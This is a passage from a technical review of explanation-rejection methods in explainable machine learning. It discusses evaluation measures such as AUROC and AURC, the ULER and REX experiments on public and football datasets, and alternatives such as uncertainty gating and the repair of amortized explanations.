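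The later paper *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) adopts the new measure, AUGRC. It joins the points of the curve with straight lines, as the table above does, and notes that a cruder sum can change which system scores best. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) kept the older approach in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. They used excess AURC, which subtracts the best AURC possible at the same accuracy, and found that the malware detector with the best F1 score, a common measure of detection performance, never had the most reliable confidence ranking. Traub and colleagues argue that excess AURC inherits AURC's flaws, but the extra weight it puts on confident mistakes may suit an organisation that plans to answer only its most confident cases.

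The area under a curve cannot replace checking performance at the rejection rate an organisation will use. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a system can do well at 50% to 70% coverage and have a good area while doing badly at 80%. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports AURC and AUROC alongside the risk at four fixed coverage levels, which seems the safest approach.

### The accepted and rejected sets

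All these measures also work for explanations if "low-quality explanation" replaces "wrong prediction". Stradiotti and colleagues report the share of low-quality explanations in the accepted set, which should be low, and in the rejected set, which should be high. They report both at 25 rejection rates, from 1% to 25%.

If the rejection rate and the overall share of poor explanations are known, the share of poor explanations among the accepted ones can be calculated from the share among the rejected ones, and vice versa. For example, if 33% of all explanations are poor, the system rejects 25%, and 22% of the accepted ones are poor, then 66% of the rejected ones must be poor (0.75 × 22% + 0.25 × 66% = 33%).

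Small test sets make the share in the rejected set unreliable. In the football study, each test set has a fifth of the 718 labelled explanations, or about 144. At a rejection rate of 1%, the rejected set has one or two explanations, and at 25% it has only 36. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates from fewer than 50 accepted predictions, and the same caution should apply to rejected explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues average over ten random splits, which helps, but every split draws on the same 718 explanations.

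Their procedure also rejects exactly the chosen percentage of each test set. A working system has to set its threshold in advance, so its rejection rate can drift when new cases differ from old ones. Herzog and colleagues tested for this by setting the threshold each month from the previous six months of scores. For most of their malware detectors, rejecting cases at that threshold worsened performance on the accepted ones.

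### AUROC on six explanations

For an explanation rejector, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen high-quality explanation scores above a randomly chosen low-quality one. Here are six made-up explanations with their scores from a rejector:

| Explanation | Score | Quality label | High-quality explanations above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | High | |
| B | 0.80 | High | |
| C | 0.66 | Low | 2 (A, B) |
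| D | 0.58 | High | |
| E | 0.43 | High | |
| F | 0.35 | Low | 4 (A, B, D, E) |

Pairing each of the four high-quality explanations with each of the two low-quality ones gives eight pairs. The rejector orders six of them correctly, so the AUROC is 6/8 = 0.75. A tie would count as half a pair.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.75. Similarly, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that turning a prediction rejector's confidence scores into more accurate probabilities rarely improves rejection, because it usually leaves the ranking unchanged.

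AUROC covers the whole ranking, but rejection affects only the bottom of it. Suppose another rejector put the two low-quality explanations in fourth and fifth place. Each would have three high-quality explanations above it, so the AUROC would again be 6/8. But if the system can reject only one explanation, this rejector removes a high-quality one, while the rejector in the table removes F, which is low-quality.

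An AUROC below 0.5 means that the score tends to rank poor explanations above good ones. In March 2026, for example, Stradiotti and colleagues used the predictor's confidence to judge explanations on the *sleepstage* data, and its AUROC was 0.24. In 76% of pairs of one good and one poor explanation, the poor one had the higher confidence, so a system that rejected low-confidence cases would mostly have withheld good explanations. Confidence was still more informative than a score with an AUROC of 0.6 would have been, because reversing it would raise the AUROC to 0.76. The team would need to decide on the reversal using training or validation data, since choosing the direction after seeing the test results would make even random scores look better than chance.

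A value slightly below or above 0.5 may be noise. On the football data, random scores averaged 0.55 in July 2025.

### Limits set by the share of poor explanations

The share of poor explanations in a dataset limits how good a rejector can look. Rabanser and Papernot give the formula for predictions. If a is the accuracy on all cases and c is the coverage, the best possible accuracy on accepted cases is 1 when c is at most a, and a/c otherwise. For explanations, let γ be the share that are poor and ρ the rejection rate. A perfect rejector then achieves

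$$\text{poor share of accepted}=\max\!\left(0,\frac{\gamma-\rho}{1-\rho}\right),\qquad \text{poor share of rejected}=\min\!\left(1,\frac{\gamma}{\rho}\right)$$

A random rejector leaves a share of γ in both sets, on average. At a rejection rate of 25%, the limits are as follows:

| Poor explanations overall | Accepted set, random rejector | Accepted set, perfect rejector | Rejected set, perfect rejector |
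|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| 33% | 33% | 11% | 100% |
| 60% | 60% | 47% | 100% |

If 60% of explanations are poor, nearly half of what users see is still poor even if the rejector never makes a mistake. If 2% are poor, at least 92% of what the system withholds is good. At low rejection rates, the accepted set barely changes. For example, if 33% of explanations are poor and the rejection rate is 1%, a perfect rejector lowers the share of poor explanations that users see to 32.3%.

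Raw shares are therefore a bad way to compare datasets. Suppose a rejector lowers the share of poor attributions in the accepted set from 33% to 22% on one dataset, and from 60% to 50% on another. If the largest possible drops are 22 and 13 points, the first rejector achieves about half of the possible improvement and the second about three-quarters, even though the first drop is larger. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a similar correction for the risk–coverage area, which rescales it between the values for a random and a perfect ranking.

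Averages over datasets have the same problem. In July 2025, Stradiotti and colleagues measured the share of poor explanations among those accepted and averaged it over eight datasets. At a 25% rejection rate, a perfect rejector could lower this share by 17 percentage points on *news*, where 48% of explanations were poor, but by only 2 points on *adult*, where 2% were. Results on *adult* therefore have little effect on the average.

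AUROC doesn't depend directly on the share of poor explanations, which makes it better for comparing datasets. But it becomes unreliable when poor explanations are rare. Each *adult* test set had 400 explanations, of which about eight were poor, so a single poor explanation appeared in about an eighth of the pairs of poor and good explanations that AUROC compares.

Even the "perfect" figures may be unattainable, because a rejector can reach them only if the labels are predictable. If a label depends on which five people happened to rate an explanation, no rejector can always get it right.

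### What the measures leave out

None of the measures for explanations shows whether the accepted predictions are accurate. Stradiotti and colleagues don't report this accuracy, although they could have calculated it easily because the test cases have known outcomes. An accuracy–rejection curve for the explanation rejector would show whether poor explanations and wrong predictions tend to occur together.

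The measures also don't account for the harm of withholding a good explanation along with its prediction. Suppose a system withholds 165 poor explanations and 85 good ones out of 1,000 cases. In the earlier example with clinicians, withholding a poor explanation raised accuracy by 5 percentage points and withholding a good one lowered it by 20. At those rates, the system gains about 8 correct decisions and loses 17. With the example's other values, a gain of 12 points and a loss of 13, it gains about 20 correct decisions and loses 11. A rejector with the same AUROC and the same shares of good and poor explanations could therefore be harmful in one workplace and useful in another.

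AURC also has this weakness when it is used to evaluate predictions. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same risk at every level of coverage but differ in usefulness, because one makes its serious errors with more confidence. It also proves that AURC can give a better score to the less useful system.

### Testing whether people decide better

Finding out whether rejection improves decisions would take an experiment on people. It needs a task with known right answers, participants who know the subject, and a rejector that the researchers trained beforehand on other people's ratings. The researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

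| Group | What participants see |
|---|---|
| Everything shown | Every prediction with its explanation |
| Full rejection | Neither the prediction nor the explanation when the rejector abstains |
| Explanation hidden | The prediction alone when the rejector abstains |
| Random rejection | Neither one in an equally large random selection of cases |

The outcome would be the accuracy of participants' final decisions on all cases, including those where the system abstained. If full rejection beat "everything shown", withholding would have helped. If it also beat "explanation hidden", there would be a reason to withhold the prediction as well. The random group would show whether the rejector's choice of cases matters or whether people do better with less advice. It would also show how withholding good and poor explanations affects accuracy, because the system would abstain on both.

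The experiment would need about 1,470 decisions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 65% on the cases that the rejector picks, at the usual 5% significance level. If each participant handled 40 cases and the rejector picked a quarter of them, that would require about 150 people per group, or 600 in total. The real number would be higher because decisions by the same person tend to be similar. Comparing full with random rejection would require even more people.

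## What the experiments found

Stradiotti and colleagues called their rejector ULER in July 2025 and renamed the revised version REX, short for "rejector of low-quality explanations", in March 2026. ULER is a support vector machine, a standard classifier that separates two groups of examples with the widest possible gap. It is trained on attributions with quality labels and extra examples based on the per-feature feedback. REX also uses each attribution's faithfulness and stability as inputs. In tests with simulated labels, both rejectors usually outperformed competing methods by a wide margin. On ratings from real people, both were only modestly better than chance.

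### Eight public datasets with a simulated expert

The July tests used eight public datasets from areas such as healthcare, economics and law. The predictor was a linear model, and an attribution counted as low-quality if it correlated poorly with a second model's attribution for the same input. For each dataset, Stradiotti and colleagues set aside 2,000 cases that they had not used to train the predictor. They used 70% of these to train the rejectors, 10% to choose settings and 20% to test them. They repeated this with ten random splits and averaged the results.

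ULER had eight rivals:

- random scores
- the predictor's confidence
- the novelty of the input, measured by its distance from the training examples
- the novelty of the attribution, measured in the same way
- stability, faithfulness and complexity, each used alone as a score
- a rejector based on PASTA, trained on the same quality labels as ULER

The table gives the AUROC of ULER and four of the rivals. The last row averages the eight results above it.

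| Dataset | ULER | PASTA-based | Faithfulness | Confidence | Input novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *compas* | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| *creditcard* | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| *adult* | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| *churn* | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| *news* | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| *wine* | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| *parkinson* | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
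| *appliances* | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

ULER scored highest on every dataset. The best of the eight rival methods on each dataset was 0.14 behind on average. Inverting the worst scores wouldn't help much. Input novelty on *adult* would rise from 0.30 to 0.70, still well below ULER's 0.85.

The result on *adult* is also impressive because only 2% of its explanations were poor, so ULER had about 28 poor ones to learn from in each training set.

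ULER's standard deviation over the ten splits was between 0.01 and 0.04. This measures how much the result varied when the researchers divided the same cases differently, so it is weak evidence of how well ULER would do on new data. ULER's lead was smallest on *creditcard* and *churn*, at 0.05, and on *compas*, where ULER scored 0.75 and stability scored 0.69, each with a standard deviation of 0.04.

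Stradiotti and colleagues also counted the poor explanations that users would still see at rejection rates from 1% to 25%. ULER left about 20% fewer than the PASTA-based rejector, 27% fewer than rejection by confidence and 31% fewer than random rejection. These must be relative reductions, because at a rejection rate of 25% even a perfect rejector can't lower the share of poor explanations by more than 25 percentage points. If random rejection left 20% of the accepted explanations poor, a 31% reduction would leave about 14%.

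Confidence did badly on most datasets but nearly matched faithfulness on *adult* and *churn*, possibly because the faithfulness score was mostly an indirect measure of confidence on those two. If an attribution has no zeros, the faithfulness formula depends only on how far the prediction moves when all the features change, and confident predictions tend to have further to move.

### Other explainers and another simulated expert

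The July paper repeats these tests with LIME instead of KernelSHAP. ULER's average barely changed, at 0.85, but its scores varied much more across datasets. It scored 1.00 on *compas* and *news*, but only 0.57 on *wine*.

The perfect score on *compas* was easy to achieve. The novelty of the attribution also scored 1.00 there, without using any labels. Complexity scored 0.00 because every poor explanation was simpler than every good one, so a single threshold on complexity would also have separated them perfectly.

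Another repeat used a support vector machine with a curved boundary as the second model, instead of a random forest. ULER's average rose to 0.91, against 0.70 for the PASTA-based rejector. ULER came first on seven datasets and tied with stability on *creditcard*, at 0.99. But the second model was a strange choice of expert, because its balanced accuracy on the classification datasets averaged 0.67, slightly below the predictor's 0.69. ULER learned to recognise where the two models' attributions disagreed, but there was no particular reason to think the expert's were right.

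Some of the reported numbers also look wrong. In the main results, the stability and complexity rows contain the same eight averages and standard deviations in a different order, which is very unlikely to be a coincidence. If this is a mistake, it hardly affects ULER's lead, because no value in either row exceeds 0.76 and ULER scores below 0.76 only on *compas*.

The LIME results have a similar problem. The rows for random scores and input novelty are identical to those for KernelSHAP on all eight datasets, and so are the confidence results on the four classification datasets. The LIME and KernelSHAP results should differ because the labels depend on the explanations. If the confidence results are correct, confidence beat ULER on *churn* by 0.85 to 0.74, which contradicts the claim that ULER was best on every dataset.

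### Analysis: what the July comparison tests

Of the eight methods compared with ULER, only the PASTA-based one learned from the quality labels. The other seven used no examples of the simulated expert's judgments, while ULER trained on up to 1,400 per dataset, so it is unsurprising that ULER outperformed them.

The comparison with the PASTA-based rejector is fairer, but Stradiotti and colleagues kept only PASTA's final scoring stage, which they describe as a linear layer. A linear score can learn that higher or lower values are better, but not that the best value is in the middle. For example, if an expert thinks a close defender should get an attribution of about −0.10 and objects to both −0.01 and −0.30, no linear score based on that attribution alone can rank −0.10 above both.

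This competing rejector also seems to have trained poorly. On *compas* with LIME, its AUROC averaged 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.48. A spread that large is practically possible only if it scored close to 1 in three of the ten repeats and close to 0 in the other seven. An AUROC close to 0 means it ranked almost everything backwards, so it is not a strong baseline here.

Without the extra training examples, ULER is an ordinary classifier. This version averaged 0.85, only 0.02 below the full method, so most of ULER's advantage comes from having labels and a suitable classifier. Anyone building such a system can therefore get most of the benefit from a standard tool. A comparison with other standard tools given the same labels, such as a random forest, would have been useful.

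There is another reason why these tests were easier than they look. For a linear predictor, the exact Shapley value of feature i is

$$z_i=w_i(x_i-\bar x_i)$$

where w is the feature's weight, x its value and x̄ its average in the background data. Suppose a linear football model subtracts 0.01 from its output for each metre from the goal, and the average shot comes from 21 metres. A shot from nine metres then gets +0.12 for distance. Anyone who knows the weight and the average can work backwards from +0.12 to nine metres.

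ULER received only the attribution, but this effectively contained the input too, apart from estimation error and features with zero weight. This holds for the four datasets with numerical targets and probably holds approximately for the other four. Stradiotti and colleagues concluded from these tests that explanations alone are often enough to judge quality. That may be true only when the predictor is simple enough for the explanation to reveal the input.

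### Five datasets with three conditions

The March 2026 tests used five datasets and the stricter three-part definition of quality. Lists of acceptable and unacceptable features replaced the second model. REX's AUROC ranged from 0.67 on *iknl*, the breast cancer data, to 0.99 on *compas*. Stradiotti and colleagues report that REX outperformed prediction rejectors and single measures of explanation quality.

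The design of these tests strongly favours REX, because its input contains everything needed to work out the labels. The faithfulness and stability labels come from applying cut-offs to two numbers that REX receives. The plausibility label depends only on which relevance scores are zero, and REX receives those scores too. Most rival methods received only part of this information, or none. For example, a faithfulness score doesn't show whether an explanation failed because it was unstable or because it used a defendant's race.

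On *compas*, REX came close to the perfect score that this information makes possible. Its score of 0.67 on *iknl* is more surprising, because a short program with the same inputs could score 1.00. One possible reason is that the plausibility rule separates a score of 0.0001 from a score of 0, a difference most classifiers can barely detect. Another may be that *iknl* has eight listed features to check, while *compas* has two.

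The high and low scores both raise doubts about REX. The high scores come from tests where the input contained the answer, and the low scores show that REX sometimes failed to find it. Comparing REX with a decision tree trained on the same inputs would have been more informative than comparing it with another single metric.

How well REX compares also depends on the baseline. On *sleepstage*, REX scored 0.77. The predictor's confidence scored 0.24, or 0.76 when reversed, so REX's main advantage over confidence there may have been that its scores ran in the right direction.

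Stradiotti and colleagues repeated the March tests with LIME, with labels from the language model Llama and with different cut-offs. These variations test whether the results depend on one explainer or cut-off. REX's inputs and labels still overlap, because both include faithfulness and stability. The Llama ratings at least make the plausibility part harder to predict, because no short rule reproduces them.

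### Ratings from people who know football

The football ratings avoid most of these problems, because nobody can calculate them from the attribution. After filtering, there were 718 labelled explanations, so each split had about 503 for training, 72 for choosing settings and 144 for testing. These are the July results, with the standard deviation over ten splits:

| Rejector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ULER | 0.63 ± 0.05 |
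| Stability | 0.55 ± 0.11 |
| Faithfulness | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Random scores | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| PASTA-based | 0.51 ± 0.09 |
| Confidence | 0.46 ± 0.06 |
| Complexity | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| Attribution novelty | 0.45 ± 0.04 |
| Input novelty | 0.44 ± 0.07 |

In March 2026, REX scored 0.64 and the best competing method scored 0.53. The two versions of the paper split the data differently, so the 0.01 difference between ULER and REX doesn't show any progress.

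None of the July rivals did better than random scores. This supports the claim that the common metrics don't predict what people think of an explanation, at least for this model and these participants. It also fits the near-zero correlations between faithfulness and human ratings that Kazmierczak and colleagues found for images.

The random scores also show that the results are noisy. Their true AUROC is 0.5 by definition, but they averaged 0.55. ULER's lead over them was 0.08, which isn't much larger than that 0.05 error.

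Stradiotti and colleagues used a paired t-test to compare ULER with the PASTA-based rejector and reported p < 0.01. The test treats the ten splits as independent, but they all divide the same 718 explanations, so any two training sets share most of their examples. A well-known correction by Nadeau and Bengio allows for this by increasing the estimated uncertainty:

$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}+\frac{20}{70}}}$$

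Here d̄ is the average difference between the two rejectors, s is the standard deviation of the differences, and 20/70 is the size of the test set relative to the training set. The ordinary test has only the 1/10 under the square root. The correction reduces t by about half, so a result that just reached p = 0.01 would have p ≈ 0.13. The corrected p-value would be below the usual 0.05 level only if the original was below about 0.002.

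The evidence that ULER beats chance is stronger. With the same correction, comparing its 0.63 ± 0.05 with 0.5 gives p ≈ 0.002. ULER seems to have learned something about what people dislike, but how much better it is than the best alternative is less clear.

ULER also rejected more poor explanations than the PASTA-based rejector in about 84% of the comparisons across rejection rates. These comparisons overlap heavily, because a system that rejects an explanation at a 10% rejection rate also rejects it at 11%.

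In the per-feature feedback, annotators marked an average of 1.8 of the five features as wrong in low-quality explanations and 0.7 in high-quality ones. This gives some reassurance that the ratings are meaningful, because people who disliked an explanation could usually point to a specific fault. But the same people answered both questions one after the other, and someone who has just given an explanation a 1 may feel obliged to mark a feature as wrong. The 0.7 average also means that people often accepted an explanation while objecting to part of it.

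### Analysis: what an AUROC of 0.63 would mean in use

AUROC doesn't directly show how many explanations a system would withhold wrongly. Suppose that 330 of 1,000 explanations are poor and the system rejects 250. If the scores of good and poor explanations both follow bell curves with the same spread, the results would be roughly as follows:

| AUROC | Poor explanations withheld | Good explanations withheld | Poor share of what users see |
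|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (random) | 83 | 167 | 33% |
| 0.63 (ULER, human ratings) | 117 | 133 | 28% |
| 0.87 (ULER, simulated average) | 193 | 57 | 18% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 250 | 0 | 11% |

At 0.63, more than half of the explanations the system withholds are good. The user loses 133 good explanations and their predictions, while the system catches 34 more poor explanations than random rejection would.

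Whether rejecting explanations is worthwhile depends on what people do without the system. In an earlier example with clinicians, withholding a poor explanation raised accuracy by 12 percentage points and withholding a good one lowered it by 13. A rejector with an AUROC of 0.87 would gain about 23 correct decisions and lose 7. One with an AUROC of 0.63 would gain 14 and lose 17, so the clinicians would be better off without it. Rejecting fewer cases would reduce the damage, because the lowest-scoring explanations are the most likely to be poor.

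### Analysis: why the results were worse with people

Stradiotti and colleagues blame the drop from 0.87 to 0.63 on disagreement between raters. They predict that labels from a single expert would be more consistent and that performance would then approach the simulated results, but the only "single experts" in the July tests were machine-learning models.

It is possible to work out how much disagreement their explanation needs. If some labels are wrong at random, the measured AUROC moves towards 0.5:

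$$\text{measured}-0.5=(1-\alpha-\beta)(\text{true}-0.5)$$

where α is the share of "low-quality" labels that are wrong and β is the share of "high-quality" labels that are wrong. For a true AUROC of 0.87 to look like 0.63, α and β have to add up to about 0.65. Roughly a third of the labels in each group would have to be wrong.

That is plausible, though it is a lot given that a filter had already removed the most disputed explanations. Wardatzky and colleagues' raters of film recommendations agreed little, with an alpha between 0.04 and 0.11. If football raters agreed as little, averaging 4.3 ratings per explanation would put an explanation on the wrong side of the cut-off about 30% to 37% of the time, assuming bell-shaped ratings and a cut-off near the middle. Football fans probably agree more about what makes a good chance, and if so, noise explains only part of the drop.

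There are several other possible causes, which more consistent raters would not fix. ULER had about 500 training examples instead of up to 1,400. The participants saw every player in the picture, while the attribution covered only the positions of the shooter, the goalkeeper and the nearest defender. The football predictor was a set of decision trees, so ULER could not recover the input from the attribution as it could with a linear model.

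To test which explanation is right, one football analyst could rate the same 718 attributions, which would take about ten hours at the original participants' pace. If a rejector trained on those ratings scored above 0.8, that would mean disagreement among raters was the main problem. If it stayed near 0.65, a hospital or bank would have little reason to expect better results from its own experts.

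Someone could also run the simulation with only 500 perfectly consistent labels and a tree-based predictor. If ULER's AUROC then fell well below 0.87, that would mean the public benchmarks were too easy.

### Data, code and later work

No independent team seems to have published a replication. One would take little computing time, since the July experiments ran in about two days on a single desktop computer. Stradiotti and colleagues included their code and data in the supplementary material, with instructions for preparing the data. In March 2026, they also announced the public release of the 1,050 annotated football explanations. Other researchers could use these to measure how much the raters agreed and to test other classifiers on the same labels.

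The July version includes the checklist that NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, requires with submissions. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, lists the paper as a 2025 publication but doesn't name a conference or journal.

No published work appears to have used ULER, REX or the football ratings to build or test another system yet. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) cites the July version but deals with the reverse problem of explaining why a model abstained. Its method searches for the smallest set of feature values that accounts for a linear model's decision, including a decision to reject.

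## Detecting or handling poor explanations by other means

Training a rejector on human labels is expensive, and on real ratings the rejector was only modestly better than chance. Other methods address part of the same problem. Some detect doubtful explanations without human feedback, and some replace a poor explanation with a better one. Others use human feedback to choose between explanations or to correct the predictor. With most of these methods, the user still gets the prediction.

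### Rejecting explanations where data are scarce

Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* that an attribution is of little use where the predictor had almost no training data, because an attribution describes the predictor. They reject the explanation when epistemic uncertainty is high and treat the lack of training data as the explanation instead.

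One of their measures uses a random forest. Let p_k be the class probabilities from tree k, and let H be the entropy, which is high when the classes are about equally likely. The epistemic uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{EU}(x)=H\!\left(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\right)-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

In the earlier example, two equally credible models give class A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.15. The average probability, 0.55, has an entropy of 0.99 bits, while the two models' entropies, 0.29 and 0.61 bits, average 0.45. The epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.54 bits. It would be zero if both models gave 0.55. Zhu and colleagues also tried a measure based on the distance to the centre of each class and another based on the nearest training examples.

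Where epistemic uncertainty is low, they use aleatoric uncertainty to pick the type of explanation. They show a counterfactual where the classes overlap, because a small change is enough to reach the other class, and an attribution elsewhere. On ten datasets, the correlation between aleatoric uncertainty, measured with nearest neighbours, and the distance to the counterfactual was between −0.45 and −0.89. The negative correlation follows almost by construction, because their counterfactual is the nearest training example from another class and the uncertainty measure is high where such examples are close by.

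The evidence for the rejection rule itself is thin. Zhu and colleagues plot how many explanations each threshold rejects, but the plot doesn't show whether the rejected ones are worse. They also give individual cases, such as a glass sample that was an outlier on the two features its attribution ranked highest.

They also ran an indirect test, dropping the 30% of cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty and checking whether aleatoric uncertainty then predicted fragile SHAP attributions better. With the nearest-neighbour measure, the correlation rose on eight of the ten datasets and didn't change on the other two. With the random forest measure, it rose on four and fell on five.

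### Deciding before computing the explanation

REX can't score an attribution until the explainer has produced it. Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, decide earlier, using how much the members of an ensemble disagree about the prediction. If they disagree too much, the system skips the explanation. Relative to explaining every case, the cost is

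$$q=\frac{u}{n}+(1-\rho)$$

where u is the number of model runs needed to estimate the uncertainty, n the number needed for one explanation, and ρ the rejection rate. For a neural network with u = 50 and LIME with n = 5,000, rejecting half the cases gives q = 0.01 + 0.5 = 0.51. Nearly all of the saving comes from skipping explanations, and skipping half of them at random would save just as much. The method is therefore only worthwhile if it skips the right ones.

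Mikriukov and colleagues report strong negative correlations between uncertainty and "stability", by which they mean robustness to input noise, not similarity between reruns. They added increasing amounts of noise to up to 100 test cases per dataset, averaged the uncertainty and the robustness at each noise level, and correlated the averages. Noise tends to raise uncertainty and change attributions, so this correlation can be near −1 even if uncertainty doesn't predict which individual explanations are fragile. One type of noise had only three levels, and three values in random order give a perfect negative correlation one time in six.

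Their next test does compare individual cases. They sorted the predictions of a random forest by uncertainty, took 50 cases from each third, and added a little noise. On all three datasets and at every noise level, attributions changed most for the most uncertain cases.

They then measured rejection on 500 cases per dataset, each at ten noise levels. They counted an attribution as robust if its ranking of the features had a Kendall correlation of at least 0.7 with the ranking for the clean input. With five features, that allows one of the ten pairs to swap places. This table, worked out from their precision and recall, gives the share of accepted attributions that were fragile at each rejection rate:

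| Dataset | No rejection | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality | 35.5% | 35.2% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Dry beans | 18.9% | 11.0% | 1.1% | 0.4% |
| Rice | 12.3% | 6.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The results for beans and rice were excellent. On the wine data, rejecting 10% of cases was hardly better than rejecting at random. Mikriukov and colleagues blame the subjective quality ratings in that dataset, which leave the model about equally uncertain everywhere. A team can check for this in advance by dividing the standard deviation of the uncertainty by its mean. This ratio was 0.50 for wine, 1.57 for beans and 1.44 for rice.

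Even the good results may overstate how well the method works. The test mixes ten noise levels and computes uncertainty from the noisy inputs, so the method may partly be recognising which inputs the researchers distorted most. The method also did less well with a neural network and LIME. On the wine data, rejecting half the cases made the accepted attributions slightly less robust (0.725 against 0.747).

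To test faithfulness, Mikriukov and colleagues replaced the top-ranked features with their median values and measured how much the prediction changed in log-odds. It changed much more when uncertainty was low, which they take as a sign of more faithful attributions. But a fall from 99% to 50% is a change of 4.6 in log-odds, while a fall from 60% to 50% is only 0.4. If the low-uncertainty predictions were also the more confident ones, they had further to fall whichever features were replaced. Replacing the same number of low-ranked features would have been a useful control.

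In another test, they added pure-noise features and retrained the models. These features received a larger share of the total attribution in uncertain cases. If the retrained models did rely on the noise in those cases, the attributions were faithful and the fault was in the predictor.

### Why confidence and novelty failed in the other tests

These results seem to contradict Stradiotti and colleagues, who found that confidence and input novelty barely predicted explanation quality. On the football ratings in March 2026, novelty had an AUROC of 0.39, so people tended to prefer the explanations of unusual shots. Both sets of results can be right, because the studies measured different kinds of uncertainty and quality.

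Confidence mixes the two types of uncertainty, so it can be the same whether the models in an ensemble agree or conflict. Novelty is closer to epistemic uncertainty, but it measures only distance, so an unusual feature value increases it even if the feature hardly affects the prediction.

The papers differ even more in what they mean by "quality". Zhu, Mikriukov and their colleagues mostly tested whether an attribution stays similar when the input changes slightly. Stradiotti and colleagues based their labels on a second model's attributions, lists of acceptable features or people's opinions. The March labels also included faithfulness and stability between reruns, neither of which measures robustness to a noisy input.

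The predictor matters too. Stradiotti and colleagues used linear models for the public datasets, where a feature's exact score is its weight w times its distance from the average. Adding noise ε to the feature changes the score by wε, however unusual the input is. Unusual inputs tend to have larger scores, so noise is less likely to change the ranking of their features. With a linear model, attributions could therefore be *more* robust for novel inputs. Mikriukov and colleagues' tests on individual cases mainly used random forests, which don't have this property.

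Epistemic uncertainty could replace a rejector trained on human labels if the main worry is fragile explanations of unfamiliar cases. It would not catch a shortcut, such as relying on the use of a portable machine in the pneumonia data. Many of those patients were scanned with one, so every model in an ensemble would probably learn the same shortcut, and the models would agree. Nobody seems to have tested whether ensemble disagreement predicts people's judgments in the football ratings.

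### Repairing the explanation

If the explainer made an approximation error, more computation can fix it, so the explanation need not be withheld. Monteiro Paes and colleagues start with an *amortized explainer*, a model trained to predict the attribution in a single step instead of running the predictor many times. It is fast but sometimes wrong, so they developed two scores for finding its likely errors.

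*Deep uncertainty* requires training the amortized explainer k times from different random starting points (20 in their tests). The score is the variance of the k relevance scores, averaged over the d features:

$$s_{\text{deep}}(x)=\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathrm{Var}\bigl(z_i^{(1)},\dots,z_i^{(k)}\bigr)$$

It will miss any mistake that all the copies share. *Learned uncertainty* comes from another network, which they train to predict the squared difference between the fast attribution and a slower one based on sampling:

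$$s_{\text{learn}}=\arg\min_{s}\sum_x\bigl[s(x)-\mathrm{MSE}(z_{\text{fast}},z_{\text{sampled}})\bigr]^2$$

This is much like training REX, except that a computer can produce as many labels as the team can afford to run. The table gives the error of the fast attributions compared with near-exact Shapley values, first for all cases and then for the half that the scores rated most reliable:

| Task | All cases | Most reliable half |
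|---|---|---|
| Income (*adult*) | 0.014 | 0.003 |
| Article sharing (*news*) | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Toxic text (Toxigen) | 0.032 | 0.007 |

On the two text datasets, learned uncertainty was almost as good as ranking the cases by their true error.

For the doubtful cases, the system computes a sampled attribution and blends it with the fast one:

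$$z=\lambda z_{\text{fast}}+(1-\lambda)z_{\text{sampled}}$$

Monteiro Paes and colleagues choose a separate λ for each group of cases with similar uncertainty. Suppose the fast attributions have a mean squared error of 0.03, the sampled ones have 0.06, and their errors are unrelated. The best λ is then 2/3, and the blend has an error of 0.02, lower than either. On *news* and Toxigen, the sampled attributions were also worse than the fast ones, so switching to them increased the error, while blending reduced it.

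The text experiments used a sampling method that needs 12 runs of the predictor per token, plus one, or 1,201 runs for a 100-token review. Repairing the explanations for only a fifth of the reviews brings the average down to about 240 runs. On Yelp, this was enough to give the worst 4% of explanations a better rank correlation than the worst 10% had before.

Repair is better than rejection when the problem is approximation error, since the user gets both the prediction and a better explanation. But repair can at best produce accurate Shapley values. For the pneumonia model, those would still rank the X-ray machine first, and the doctor would still object. The five-feature football model has no approximation error of this kind to repair, because KernelSHAP already covers every subset of its features.

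Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest sending uncertain cases to an explainer that uses more computation, but they don't test this idea. Extra computation can remove sampling noise, but it can't make up for missing training data.

### Choosing explanations by their results

In *Learning to Explain Selectively*, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022) judged an explanation by whether it helped someone answer correctly. They used Quizbowl, a trivia game in which the clues appear word by word, from hardest to easiest, and players can interrupt to answer. An AI always showed its best guess. The system could add other likely answers, similar past questions, highlighted words or advice on when to answer.

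A selector picked one of 20 combinations for each player and question, including showing no explanation. It predicted the player's score under each combination from the question, the player's record and the AI's confidence. It also favoured combinations it had little data on, to keep learning. A correct answer halfway through a question earned 0.3 points, and one at the end earned 0.05.

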